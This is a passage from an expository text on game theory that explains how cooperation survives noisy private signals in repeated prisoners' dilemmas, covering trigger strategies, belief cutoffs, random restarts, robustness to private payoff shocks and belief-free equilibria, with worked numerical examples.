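| Defect, good | με / [μ(1 − ε − ξ) + (1 − μ)(ε + ξ)] | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Defect, bad | μξ / [μ(ε + ξ) + (1 − μ)(1 − ε − ξ)] | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The denominator in each rule is the probability of the player's signal. The numerator is the joint probability that the player received this signal, the opponent was following the trigger strategy, and the opponent received a good signal and will therefore carry on.

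A first good signal lifts the belief from 0.736 to 0.973, and a second lifts it to 0.979. Further good signals hardly move it, because it approaches a ceiling of

θ = (1 − 3ε − 2ξ)/(1 − 2ε − 2ξ),

which is about 0.980 here. However long the good record, the opponent may have received a false bad signal in the period that has just ended, and the player has had no chance to notice the consequences. If the belief ever stood above the ceiling, a good signal would lower it.

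A bad signal in the first period cuts the belief that the opponent is still cooperating to 0.053, because more than a quarter of opponents defect from the start and false signals are rare. After a long good record, permanent defection from the start is no longer a plausible explanation, and the belief falls only to 0.485. *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private* (Sekiguchi, 2000) explains why it always falls below one half. The bad signal may be false and the opponent still cooperating, or it may be correct because the opponent received a false bad signal one period earlier and switched to defection. Each explanation involves exactly one error, so the two are equally likely if both players' signals are equally reliable. In every other explanation the opponent is already defecting, which pushes the probability of continued cooperation below one half.

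More accurate monitoring makes both errors rarer by the same proportion, so the comparison doesn't change. Even if only one signal in a thousand were wrong, a late bad signal would cut the belief to 0.499.

### Between one half and the ceiling

Bhaskar and Obara require the cutoff to lie between 1/2 and the ceiling. If it were 0.4, a player who saw a bad signal after a long good record would hold a belief of 0.485 and keep cooperating. The opponent could then build up a good record and cheat without being punished. A cutoff above 1/2 prevents this because a bad signal always takes the belief below the cutoff.

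A cutoff above the ceiling would cause the opposite problem. At a discount factor of 0.525, the cutoff is 0.984. A player who cooperated in the first period and saw a good signal would be only 98.0% sure of the opponent, and so would defect despite the signal.

After the first period, a cooperating player's belief is always between 0.973 and 0.980, and a defecting player's is never above 0.485, so both are far from the cutoff of 0.736. Players are therefore indifferent only in the first period, which makes this equilibrium a good candidate to survive private payoff shocks.

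Comparing the two strategies leaves open whether a player could gain by switching between them over time. A suspicious player with a belief of 0.485 could give the opponent one more chance by cooperating again, then continuing if the next signal is good (which would restore her belief to 0.959) and defecting if it is bad. This plan is the trigger strategy itself, which at that belief yields 0.138 less than permanent defection. A trusting player could try cheating once and then returning to cooperation. After cheating, however, she would believe with probability at least 0.98 that the opponent had switched to defection, so she would have no reason to return. Cheating once therefore leads to permanent defection, which yields 0.134 less than the trigger strategy when her belief is at its ceiling.

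The original proof lacked this step. According to Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, Sekiguchi had shown that a player should cooperate when very confident of the opponent and defect when very suspicious, but not what to do in between. He needed the restriction on payoffs to keep beliefs out of that intermediate range. Sekiguchi later accepted that the restriction was unnecessary and described his earlier treatment of best replies as "a bit sloppy".

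Strategies that depend on beliefs also specify what players should do after their own mistakes. The trigger strategy, stated in terms of signals, doesn't specify what a player should do after she cooperates by accident when she should have defected. In Bhaskar and Obara's version, she updates her belief as usual and compares it with 0.736.

### Why patient players need to start again

A payoff of 0.596 is well below the 1 that full cooperation would bring. Most of the shortfall comes from the opening draw, because both players draw the trigger strategy only 54% of the time. Noise adds little, since two trigger players still earn 0.955.

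Players who randomise cannot earn more than the defecting strategy earns against a cooperative opponent, a limit the traders also faced. With little noise, this limit is about (1 − δ)(1 + *g*), which is close to 1 only if δ is close to *g*/(1 + *g*), the lowest discount factor at which trigger strategies work even without noise. Just above that value, the punishment barely outweighs the gain from cheating, so the two strategies are equally attractive only if a very high share of opponents are cooperative, as with the traders' milder punishments.

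With *g* = *l* = 1 and errors of 0.02, the results are as follows.

| Discount factor | Cutoff and opening probability of cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.602 | 0.427 |
| 0.60 | 0.736 | 0.596 |
| 0.55 | 0.894 | 0.813 |
| 0.53 | 0.965 | 0.917 |

The cutoff exceeds the ceiling when the discount factor is below about 0.526, so the payoff cannot rise much above 0.93 at this level of noise. Better monitoring raises the ceiling and allows a lower discount factor. With errors of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.505, the players cooperate in the first period 98.4% of the time and earn 0.975. Bhaskar and Obara prove that the payoff approaches 1 as the noise vanishes and the discount factor approaches *g*/(1 + *g*).

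Greater patience harms cooperation here, although it normally helps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cutoff is only 0.157. A player has so much to lose from a breakdown that she keeps cooperating at a belief of 0.485, so late bad signals go unpunished. Patient players therefore need a way to make the future of the current arrangement matter less.

A public randomisation device lets players behave as if they had a lower discount factor. If their true discount factor is δ′ and they want to imitate δ, they use the device at the end of each period to continue the current round with probability δ/δ′. Otherwise they forget everything and begin again with a new private draw. Players with a discount factor of 0.9 who want to behave as if it were 0.53 would continue with probability 0.53/0.9, or 0.589. The next period of the current round then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.589 = 0.53 in their calculations.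 Nothing they do now affects what happens after a restart, so they can ignore it when choosing their actions, and they earn the same 0.917 as the less patient players.

The restarts have the same effect here as sunny weather did for the traders. In this example a round lasts 2.4 periods on average, so a breakdown ends quickly.

If the players have no public random event to watch, they can divide the game into several interleaved ones, a method Glenn Ellison introduced in 1994. Players with a discount factor of 0.9 could form six games, with periods 1, 7, 13 and so on as the first, periods 2, 8, 14 and so on as the second, and likewise for the rest. They play each game using only the record of that game. Its successive periods are six periods apart, so its discount factor is 0.9⁶, or about 0.531, and the players earn about 0.91.

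Interleaving is less flexible than restarting because the number of games must be whole. Players with a discount factor of 0.72 have a cutoff of 0.446, which is too low for them to act on a late bad signal. Splitting the game in two lowers the discount factor to 0.72² = 0.518, which is too low for trigger strategies at this level of noise. Very patient players do not have this problem, because each additional game lowers their effective discount factor only slightly. Bhaskar and Obara's result therefore requires δ to be close to 1 unless public randomisation is available, in which case any δ above *g*/(1 + *g*) is enough.

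### Starting with certain cooperation

Obara points out that the opening draw serves only to make the first signals informative. From the second period on, some players will really be defecting, because noise has given them false bad signals. Both players might therefore be able to skip the draw and start with the trigger strategy for certain.

The belief then starts at 1, and after a bad signal in the first period it is ε/(ε + ξ). For the player to respond, this must be no higher than the cutoff, and the cutoff must be below the ceiling. Bhaskar and Obara show that some cutoff satisfies both requirements only if

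ε² < ξ(1 − 3ε − 2ξ).

Independent signals never meet this condition. In the example, a first bad signal leaves the belief at 0.9800, while the ceiling is 0.9796. As in the fruit trade, a player who is certain of the other's cooperation learns nothing from a bad signal. The player's only doubt is the 2% chance that the opponent has also received a false bad signal.

However, a slight positive correlation between the errors repairs this failure. Suppose that each signal is still wrong with probability 0.02 but both are wrong with probability 0.001 instead of 0.0004, a correlation of about 0.03. A first bad signal now reduces the belief to 0.95, while the ceiling remains about 0.980. Any cutoff between these values works, and a cutoff in this range requires a discount factor between about 0.526 and 0.534. With a discount factor of 0.53, the players earn 0.968, compared with 0.917 when they have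 to randomise.

The traders needed a correlation of about 2/3 to do without mixing, because each stayed out only if they thought the other probably would too. A bad signal therefore had to change their beliefs a lot. In the repeated game, players can use restarts to bring the confidence they need to cooperate close to 1, so that even a small loss of confidence makes them defect.

### Unequal payoffs

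The players can also divide the gains from cooperation unequally. Bhaskar and Obara ask which other pairs of average payoffs they can approach, provided that each player gets at least the 0 that constant defection guarantees. The hardest case gives one player as much as possible, which is 1.5 when *g* = *l* = 1, and the other almost nothing.

To come close to this, the players begin with an unequal phase in which player 1 defects and player 2 almost always cooperates. Player 2 loses 1 per period and accepts this only because cooperation follows. After each period, a public random event ends the phase with a fixed probability. When the phase ends, player 1 starts the trigger strategy if her latest signal is good and otherwise keeps defecting. This rewards player 2 for cooperating in the last period of the phase, and since he never knows which period will be the last, he has a reason to cooperate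 in all of them. At a discount factor of 0.6 and with very little noise, the probability of ending the phase has to be 2/3. Player 2's losses during the phase and his later gains then cancel out, while player 1 earns 2 per period until the phase ends and 1 afterwards, for an average of 1.5.

Player 1 cannot randomise during the unequal phase. She would be willing to cooperate in it only if defecting earned her no more than cooperating, and her payoff in the phase would then be at most 1. But because she defects for certain, player 2 knows that any good signal he receives about her is wrong. He does not know whether her signal about him was wrong too. His best next action depends on whether a single error is more likely than two at once, which depends on the correlation between the signals.

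The wider result therefore needs a public randomisation device, very accurate signals and a discount factor above both *g*/(1 + *g*) and *l*/(1 + *l*). It also requires either that a double error is at least as likely as a given player's lone error, which is a strong form of correlation, or that *g* is at least as large as *l* and the errors are not too negatively correlated. With independent signals, the result thus covers only games in which the gain from cheating a cooperator is at least as large as the loss from being cheated. If *l* is larger than *g*, player 2 agrees to be cheated only at discount factors well above *g*/(1 + *g*), and the players can no longer bring the cutoff close to 1. Michele Piccione's construction from the same period, which keeps players indifferent throughout, needed roughly the opposite condition.

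### Larger groups

With three or more players, a new dilemma arises when player 1 receives a bad signal about player 2 but good signals about everyone else. She may think it better to keep cooperating, since her own defection could lead players who have noticed nothing to defect too.

Obara's solution is a strict trigger strategy in which a player defects permanently after a bad signal about any player. Players then need to know only whether someone has started defecting, and the number of defectors hardly matters, because with accurate signals everyone else will defect in the next period.

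Strictness also makes a bad signal stronger evidence that cooperation is ending. Suppose three players have cooperated for a long time, and player 1 now receives a bad signal about player 2. The signal may be false, or player 2 may have switched after receiving a false bad signal about player 1 or player 3 in the previous period. If the probability of a set of signals depends only on how many errors it contains, these three explanations are equally likely, and player 2 has switched in two of them. Player 1 should therefore believe with probability at least 2/3 that cooperation is ending. With *n* players, the bound is (*n* − 1)/*n*.

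More players therefore widen the range of discount factors at which the strategy works. If the gain from defecting is always *g* and the noise is very small, the range runs from *g*/(1 + *g*) to *ng*/(1 + *ng*). When *g* = 1, the lower end is 1/2, and the upper end is 2/3 for two players, 3/4 for three and 10/11 for ten. Bhaskar and Obara replace Obara's assumption about errors with the more general assumption that a bad signal always leaves a player with at least a fixed amount of doubt, however accurate the monitoring.

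Sekiguchi's 2000 article covers groups in which nobody observes everyone. Traders form a circle, and each sees only the quality of the goods received from the next trader. If a trader sends poor goods, the recipient does the same one period later, and so on round the circle until poor goods reach the trader who sent them first. This takes *n* − 1 periods in a circle of *n* traders, so larger circles require more patience. The discount factor must satisfy δ^(*n*−1) > *g*/(1 + *g*). With *g* = 1, three traders need a discount factor above 0.71 and five need one above 0.84.

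### Signals that are neither good nor bad

Real signals usually vary by degree. A shop's sales can be a little low or very low. A slightly slow week is about equally likely whether or not a rival is secretly discounting, so it would lower the owner's belief only slightly, perhaps not enough to reach the cutoff.

Bhaskar and Obara allow any finite number of signals, but they require a clear gap between good and bad ones. Every good signal must be more likely after cooperation than after defection, and every bad signal less likely. If both players cooperate and one receives a good signal, the other must almost certainly receive one too. Each bad signal must also be reasonably likely after a defection. If signals are independent, bad signals are therefore rare under cooperation, so each is strong evidence of defection. Beliefs after bad signals then stay a fixed distance below 1 while the ceiling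 for good signals approaches 1, which leaves room for a cutoff between them. There is no such gap if takings vary smoothly.

Obara acknowledges that the approach's main weakness is its need for very accurate or nearly public signals. *Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* later showed that very patient players can come close to full cooperation even if monitoring does not improve. Their signals can be correlated but must be private enough that each player learns more about the opponent's signals from their own action than from their own signal.

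### Checking other strategies

Trigger strategies are easy to analyse because a player using one is always in one of two states, still cooperating or permanently defecting. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, extend the approach to any strategy with a finite number of states. Although the number of possible histories grows without limit, a player still needs only a belief about the opponent's current state.

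Their method begins with a set of possible beliefs for each state the player can be in. It applies Bayes' rule to these beliefs for every action and signal, adds all the beliefs between the results, and repeats the process until the sets stop changing. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so a player who has no reason to deviate at the extreme points of a set has none at any belief inside it. When the opponent has two states, each set is an interval and only its two ends need checking. Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues developed a program that tests finite-state strategies in *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*.

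Phelan and Skrzypacz apply their method to two business partners who play tit-for-tat, cooperating after a good result and defecting after a bad one. The discount factor is 0.9, a good result is worth 1 and cooperating costs 0.4. Each partner's result differs from a common underlying outcome with probability only 0.025, so the results are almost public. In the long run, the probability a partner assigns to the other cooperating next lies between 0.923 and 0.972 after a good result, and between 0.036 and 0.189 after a bad one. Tit-for-tat is a best response at all four endpoints of these intervals. If the error rate rises to 0.04, the intervals widen and move towards each other, and tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium, however the partners begin.

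If the cost of cooperating falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.357, tit-for-tat is still an equilibrium when the partners begin with the right degree of doubt, but not when both are certain to cooperate in the first period. After a first bad result, a partner who was certain of the other's cooperation still believes it will continue with probability 0.203. This is slightly above the long-run maximum of 0.189, and high enough that she would rather cooperate than punish. The partners could begin by defecting for certain, but that gives them the lowest payoff of any start that works. They do better with a random device that privately recommends a first action to each of them. If the recommendations match about 92% of the time, a partner advised to cooperate is 94.5% sure that the other received the same advice, and that small doubt is enough to make her punish after a bad result.

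## Why one opening randomisation survives private preferences

In both the fruit trade and the endless prisoners' dilemma, players are indifferent only at the start, so small payoff shocks should affect only their opening choice. The shocks can replace the coin toss in that choice, as they did for Row and Column.

### The test for a repeated game

*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria with Finite Social Memory* (2012), an earlier version of Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris's chain-store article, defines the test for games played over time. In every period, each player receives a new private shock for each action, independent of all the others and drawn from a continuous distribution over a bounded range. A number η sets the size of the shocks, and the test concerns what happens as η approaches zero.

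In an equilibrium of the disturbed game for a given η, a player's action depends on the current shock as well as on the past. Averaging over the shocks gives the probability of each action. The original equilibrium survives if the disturbed games have equilibria whose action probabilities approach its own after every history.

An equilibrium is weakly purifiable if it passes the test for at least one sequence of shock distributions, and Harsanyi purifiable if it passes for every sequence. Both definitions treat each history separately, so the shocks may have to be smaller after some histories than after others. Bhaskar and colleagues wrote the definitions for games in which players move in turn, but they also apply to games with simultaneous moves and private signals if "history" means a player's private history.

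The shocks do not last, so players have no reason to act on old ones. Barton also allows lasting differences between players, as long as part of each player's preferences changes independently from period to period.

### The fruit trade with private preferences

The following derivation applies the test to the traders, with 5% spoilage and no forgiveness. Add to each trader's first-season payoff from D a private shock, with every value between −η and η equally likely. If the partner follows the cooperative plan with probability *x*, that plan is worth 1.7575*x* − 1 more than the defecting plan before the shock. A trader therefore sends high quality whenever the shock is below 1.7575*x* − 1, which has probability

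(1.7575*x* − 1 + η)/(2η).

In a symmetric equilibrium this probability equals *x*, and so

*x* = (1 − η)/(1.7575 − 2η).

This gives a cooperation probability of 0.573 at η = 0.05 and 0.570 at η = 0.01, approaching the original 0.569 as the shocks disappear. At η = 0.05, the cooperative plan is better by about 0.007 before the shock. About 57% of traders draw a shock smaller than that and cooperate, while the rest cheat. Almost all traders strictly prefer their choice.

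In the second season, each trader compares investing with staying out. The table uses the original odds, which the shocks hardly change.

| What the trader sent and received | Value of D | Value of E | Advantage of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent high quality, received good fruit | 2.85 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Sent high quality, received poor fruit | 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Sent low quality | 0 | 1 | 1 |

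A second-season shock to D would have to exceed 0.82 to change any trader's choice. Smaller shocks also average out to zero, so they do not affect the first-season calculation.

Other bounded distributions also work. If *x* were as low as (1 − η)/1.7575, no shock would make a trader cooperate, and if it were as high as (1 + η)/1.7575, every trader would. Somewhere between these values, the share of traders who cooperate must equal *x*. The range is 0.541 to 0.597 at η = 0.05 and narrows to the original 0.569 as η shrinks, so the equilibrium passes the strong version of the test.

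Passing the test shows only that there is an equilibrium close to the original one, not that traders would find it. At η = 0.05, all traders would want to cooperate if they expected 60% of partners to cooperate, and all would want to cheat if they expected 54%, whatever their shocks.

Forgiveness on sunny days brings the traders closer to full cooperation, but the plan then survives only smaller shocks to private preferences. With a forgiveness probability of 0.35 and no shocks, staying out when the sun does not shine is better than turning up by only 0.26 for a trader with poor fruit. Shocks of up to 0.05 would raise the probability of cooperation from 0.88 to 0.91, which makes spoilage a more likely explanation of poor fruit and cuts the advantage of staying out to 0.03. Some traders would then receive a large enough shock to turn up, so the original second-season plan would no longer be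 optimal. With shocks of up to 0.01, the advantage is still 0.22 and the plan remains optimal.

### The endless game

The same derivation works for the endless prisoners' dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1, a discount factor of 0.6 and signals that are wrong 2% of the time. On the scale used for long-run payoffs, a shock in one period has a weight of 1 − δ, or 0.4. The trigger strategy's advantage over permanent defection is 0.5503μ − 0.4049, where μ is the opponent's reputation. If *x* is the opening probability of cooperation, a player cooperates in the first period when 0.4 times the shock to D is below 0.5503*x* − 0.4049. Solving as before gives

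*x* = (0.4049 − 0.4η)/(0.5503 − 0.8η).

The opening probability is 0.754 at η = 0.05 and 0.739 at η = 0.01, compared with 0.736 in the original game.

In the original game, the opening probability and the cutoff belief were the same number, but shocks separate them. A player with no shock still switches at a belief of 0.736, but at η = 0.05 the switching point ranges from 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the shock. After the first period, a player who has followed the strategy never holds a belief in that range. Her belief is at least 0.973 if she is still cooperating and at most 0.485 if she should defect. Changing her choice would take a shock of about 0.33, so she ignores the shocks and follows the trigger strategy.

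A player's belief can fall within the range of switching points after her own mistake. Suppose she receives a bad signal in the first period, cooperates by accident in the second and then receives a good signal. At η = 0.05 her belief is 0.735, so her next action depends almost entirely on the sign of the shock. At η = 0.01 her belief is 0.720, which is below the range for shocks of that size, so she defects whatever the shock. How small the shocks must be depends on the history, which the test allows. Her opponent cannot see her mistake, so these cases do not affect the opponent's calculations.

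The margin of 0.33 is specific to a discount factor of 0.6. The next table gives the largest shock that never changes a later choice on the path of play, calculated from the beliefs in the original equilibrium.

| Discount factor | Payoff without shocks | Largest harmless shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.427 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.596 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 0.813 | 0.095 |
| 0.53 | 0.917 | 0.015 |

At a discount factor of 0.65, the players most easily swayed are those who have just received a bad signal after a long good record, because they are almost willing to overlook it. At the lower discount factors, the most easily swayed are those who are still cooperating. At 0.53, even a player who is 98% sure of her opponent only just prefers to cooperate, and a shock of 0.02 in favour of defecting would change her mind.

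All four equilibria pass the test because the shocks shrink to zero while the discount factor and the accuracy of the signals stay fixed. But real preferences vary by some definite amount, and the more cooperative equilibria tolerate less variation. With shocks of up to 0.05, the equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.53 does not exist, because the formula gives an opening probability above 1. Barton makes a similar point about equilibria in general, that a player's reason for reacting to information has to outweigh the private variation in preferences.

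### Starting again

Patient players restart the game at random moments, so they randomise many times. This causes no problem because each new draw is independent of the past. After a restart, each player receives a new shock and compares it with the same threshold, whether she cooperated or defected in the previous round. Her opponent's new choice also depends only on a new shock, so nothing she remembers helps her predict it.

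Opening probabilities that depended on the previous round, such as 0.8 after a good one and 0.6 after a bad one, would not survive, for the same reason as in the chain-store game. Restarts also require the shocks to be temporary, since a lasting taste for defecting would carry over from one round to the next.

Restarting does not let players tolerate larger private preference shocks. Players with a discount factor of 0.9 who restart often enough to behave as if it were 0.53 can also tolerate shocks of only about 0.015. If they restart less often and behave as if it were 0.6, they can tolerate shocks of 0.33, but they earn 0.596 instead of 0.917.

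Bhaskar and Obara's scheme for dividing the gains unequally needs an adjustment. In the unequal phase, player 2 cooperates with a high constant probability, say 0.9, and the chance that the phase will end keeps him indifferent whatever probability he uses. Because he is indifferent, symmetric payoff shocks make him cooperate only half the time, and player 1 earns 1 per period instead of nearly 2.

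The players can correct this by making the phase slightly more likely to end, which makes cooperation more attractive to player 2. With shocks of up to 0.05, raising the ending probability from 0.667 to 0.693 leads him to cooperate 90% of the time. The adjustment shrinks to zero as the shocks do, so the disturbed equilibria still approach the original.

### Shocks without a bound

These arguments rely on bounded shocks eventually becoming too small to overturn a strict preference. If the shocks instead follow a bell-shaped distribution, a very large one is always possible, however small they usually are. This hardly matters for the traders. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the opening probability is 0.574, and a trader with poor fruit would turn up only after a shock more than 16 standard deviations from the mean.

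In the infinitely repeated game, rare shocks can occur in any period, so players have to allow for them when they interpret signals. Suppose that in each period a player who is still following the trigger strategy has a 1% chance of a shock so large that she defects whatever she believes. She then expects punishment and keeps defecting. A bad signal after a long good record now has three likely explanations: the signal was false, the opponent received a false signal one period earlier, or the opponent has just had a large shock. The probability that the opponent is still cooperating falls from 0.485 without such shocks to 0.386 with them, so the player has more reason to punish.

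Frequent enough shocks could make the opening randomisation unnecessary. If both players intend to cooperate in the first period but each has a 1% chance of a large shock, a first bad signal reduces a player's belief to 0.656, compared with 0.98 without the shocks. This is below the cutoff, which rises to about 0.77 because future cooperation is less secure, so the player defects. If the chance of a large shock is only 0.1%, a first bad signal leaves the belief at 0.934 and the player ignores the signal. This equilibrium therefore disappears as the shocks shrink, leaving only the one with an opening randomisation.

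Large shocks in favour of cooperating are harder to analyse. They can make a suspicious player cooperate again, and a good signal may then bring her belief back near the cutoff. Her next action then depends on her exact belief and on her later shocks. Her opponent can no longer assume that she is following one of two continuation strategies, so a single number cannot summarise her reputation.

There is still good reason to expect the equilibrium to survive. Signals are wrong 2% of the time even without shocks, so players can explain any signal without assuming a shock. As large shocks become very rare compared with false signals, they affect players' inferences less and less. A full proof would have to show that the extra continuation strategies do not invalidate this reasoning in an infinitely repeated game.

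Games in which players see each other's moves lack this protection. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe study the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game. Backward induction predicts that the first player will end it immediately. If she lets it continue, her opponent cannot conclude that she will probably end it at her next turn, even if the shocks are independent and arbitrarily small. Unlike a new shock in each period, a shock to the payoff at an ending can directly affect several of her moves.

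### What the original papers establish

Bhaskar and van Damme prove that their mixed equilibrium exists and that every choice in the second season is strict. They state that it is "not difficult" to construct equilibria that approximate it in games with private payoff information, but they do not write out the construction. On this basis they say theirs "appears to be the first robust equilibrium" with partial cooperation under imperfect private monitoring. The fruit trade calculation supports that statement.

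Their paper also contains an equilibrium to which the argument does not apply directly. In each period, a seller chooses high or low quality and a customer decides whether to buy. The customer stops buying after receiving bad goods. The seller randomises until she has sent low quality once, then always sends low quality. Once she has sent low quality, she knows the customer received bad goods and will not buy, so both qualities earn her nothing. Bhaskar and van Damme need only show that low quality is one of her best choices.

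A payoff shock that applies even when nobody buys would break that tie. If the shock were symmetric, she would choose high quality half the time, and the customer might then want to buy again. Whether the equilibrium survives depends on the payoffs and on when the shocks apply.

Bhaskar and Obara prove that players in the infinitely repeated game have strict incentives after the first period. For the result on private payoffs, they cite an unpublished paper that Bhaskar wrote in 2000. According to their summary, it shows that when payoffs in the repeated prisoners' dilemma are random and private, there is a strict equilibrium with the same behaviour as their mixed one. Players cooperate or defect in the first period depending on their private payoffs, then follow the trigger strategy regardless of their later payoffs. Bhaskar and Obara consider the result relevant because similar shocks had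 destroyed all cooperation in Bhaskar's earlier model of overlapping generations, where players could only repeat an equilibrium of the stage game.

In their conclusion, Bhaskar and Obara compare their equilibrium with those of Piccione and of Ely and Välimäki, in which each player randomises to keep the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every or nearly every stage. A player's best choice then does not depend on beliefs about the opponent, which removes the difficult inference problem. But a player who is indifferent throughout has no strict preference to outweigh a private payoff shock. Bhaskar and Obara thought that such equilibria seemed "less likely to survive" private payoff information, and in 2000 they described the question as a subject of current research.

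## Why strategies that rest on indifference do not survive

When Bhaskar and Obara raised their doubts, equilibria based on constant indifference were becoming the leading approach to private monitoring. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, recalls that for some time researchers agreed that these equilibria were the most promising tool. Each player keeps the other indifferent, so neither has to infer what the other has seen.

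An equilibrium is belief-free if each player's continuation strategy is a best reply to the other's, whatever private history the other has. In an ordinary equilibrium, a strategy only has to be best on average, given what the player believes about the other's history.

### Punishing by exactly the right amount

Olszewski's simplest example is a prisoners' dilemma that, after subtracting 1 from every payoff, is the familiar one with *g* = *l* = 1. A player always gains 1 by defecting and always loses 2 when the other player defects instead of cooperating. Each signal is correct with probability *p*.

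Each player looks only at the latest signal. After a good one the player cooperates, and after a bad one the player defects with probability β. Suppose that she defects today. She gains 1, but the chance that he receives a bad signal rises by 2*p* − 1, so the chance that he defects tomorrow rises by (2*p* − 1)β. Each such defection costs her 2. The gain and the discounted loss cancel when

1 = 2δ(2*p* − 1)β.

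With a discount factor of 0.6 and signals that are wrong 2% of the time, β is 0.868. His latest signal affects how likely he is to defect today, but whether or not he does, defecting raises her payoff today by 1 and lowers her discounted expected payoff tomorrow by the same amount. She is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, and willing to follow the rule herself.

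If she always cooperated, he would defect against her only after a false bad signal, and then 87% of the time, so he would defect in 1.7% of periods. Her payoff would be 0.965. Since she is indifferent between always cooperating and following the rule, the rule gives her the same payoff. The table compares this with the equilibrium in which players randomise once at the start, at the same level of noise.

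| Discount factor | Chance of defecting after a bad signal | Payoff | Payoff with one opening randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.917 |
| 0.60 | 0.868 | 0.965 | 0.596 |
| 0.65 | 0.801 | 0.968 | 0.427 |
| 0.90 | 0.579 | 0.977 | 0.917, with restarts |

Patience now helps because patient players need only a mild punishment. They don't need restarts, and it doesn't matter whether their signals are correlated.

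### What belief-free equilibria achieved

Michele Piccione used this approach in 2002 to prove a folk theorem for the two-player prisoners' dilemma with almost perfect private monitoring. Under a folk theorem, patient players can achieve any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone. Ely and Välimäki (2000) proved the same result with much simpler strategies in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, also published as an article in 2002.

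The theorem covers the unequal divisions that Bhaskar and Obara found difficult, such as 1.5 for player 1 and almost nothing for player 2. Olszewski lets player 1 defect freely in some periods, while player 2 must be willing to cooperate in every period. Player 2 gives up 1 each time he cooperates, and only player 1's behaviour in her remaining periods can compensate him. The most she can do in one of those periods is switch from certain defection to certain cooperation, which is worth 2 to him. If she defected freely in exactly half the periods, compensating him would take the full 2 in each remaining period, and any noise or discounting would make that too little. Olszewski therefore lets her defect freely in *m* periods out of every 2*m* + 1, a share that approaches one half as *m* grows.

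Ely, Hörner and Olszewski worked out the general theory for two players in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2004; published in *Econometrica* in 2005). Any payoff that belief-free strategies can achieve with a fixed public randomisation device can also be achieved with only two states, one generous to the opponent and one harsh. But outside the prisoners' dilemma, belief-free strategies usually do not yield a folk theorem, even as the noise disappears.

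Later work relaxed the need for accurate signals. Jehiel and Samuelson describe how Matsushima and Yamamoto replaced the single period with a long review phase, in which players collect many weak signals before deciding whether to punish. The review method requires independent signals, because otherwise a player could guess how the review was going halfway through. Takuo Sugaya later extended the folk theorem to correlated signals.

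Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, applied a similar idea to public monitoring. They show that players who all see the same public signal can sometimes use it better if they also consider their own past actions, which the others did not see. Their strategies for the prisoners' dilemma have two states, and each player's best strategy does not depend on which state the other is in. Ely and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper as proof that such strategies can achieve more than any perfect public equilibrium when the discount factor is fixed or the signals are not rich enough.

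A player's behaviour in these equilibria has little to do with the player's own incentives. Ely and colleagues show that if the same actions are optimal in each period of two belief-free equilibria, player 1's strategy from one and player 2's from the other also form an equilibrium. Player 1 could be lenient or harsh, and player 2 would have no reason to change strategy.

### A public good and a small difference in tastes

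Barton shows how private preferences affect such strategies in a public-goods game. In each period, two players each choose a contribution between 0 and 1, and each unit contributed is worth κ to both players. With κ = 0.6, a player who contributes a unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, a net loss of 0.4. If the game were played only once, neither would contribute, although each would earn 0.2 if both contributed fully.

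In what Barton calls the proportional response equilibrium, each player has an expected contribution and reduces it in proportion to the other's last shortfall. The reduction per unit of shortfall is

(1 − κ)/(δκ),

which is 0.741 when the discount factor is 0.9. Withholding a unit saves a player 0.4 today. Tomorrow the other player gives 0.741 less, which costs her 0.9 × 0.741 × 0.6, or 0.4. She is therefore indifferent between all contributions from 0 to 1, including whichever one the rule prescribes.

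The rule also works with noisy private signals if they are correct on average and their errors are not too large. Suppose both players expect contributions of 0.8 and one of them receives a signal of 0.6. She should give 0.8 − 0.741 × 0.2, or about 0.65. This reaction is much gentler than that of a trigger strategy, and one accidental shortfall does not end cooperation.

Now suppose each player's κ varies a little around 0.6, with a new private draw each period. Barton interprets the draws as liquidity shocks, which affect how much a player values cash that day. A player with a κ of 0.61 saves only 0.39 by withholding a unit and still expects to lose 0.4 tomorrow, so she contributes everything. At 0.59 she would save 0.41, so she contributes nothing. The signal of 0.6 changes neither decision. Only a player whose κ is exactly 0.6 is willing to give 0.65, and the probability of drawing that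 value is zero.

The equilibrium then breaks down. If neither player reacts to signals, withholding today has no consequences tomorrow, so both players contribute nothing. Narrowing the range of κ doesn't help, since players with κ of 0.6001 and 0.5999 still make opposite choices and ignore the signal. The traders with poor fruit, by contrast, would have needed a shock of more than 0.82 to change their minds.

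### The private sunspot principle

Economists call an event a "sunspot" if it has no effect on payoffs but people might react to it anyway. The weather between the two fruit seasons was a public sunspot. Each trader had a good reason to react to it, because the other trader could see it too and would react. In the public goods game, the signal is a private sunspot, since it affects neither the player's payoffs nor what she expects the other player to do. Barton's private sunspot principle is that players do not base their actions on such information.

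Barton proves this result in a model with one agent and one designer. The agent privately observes a state, which does not affect her payoffs, and then chooses an action. The designer sees the action but not the state, and has committed in advance to a consequence for each action. In a repeated game, the agent is any one of the players and the state is her private history. The consequences are the continuation payoffs that the other players' strategies attach to her actions.

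If the designer knows the agent's preferences exactly, he can choose consequences that make her indifferent between all actions worth considering. Any rule for choosing among them based on the state is then optimal for her. Barton calls this "abusing indifference", because the theorist who writes down the equilibrium decides how an indifferent player will behave.

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences have a density, a condition that Barton calls prevalence. With finitely many actions, prevalence means that no exact combination of payoffs has a positive probability. In the public goods game, it is enough for κ to have a density, which can be arbitrarily narrow as long as no single value has a positive probability. If nine players in ten had a κ of exactly 0.6, they would be indifferent and could follow the rule.

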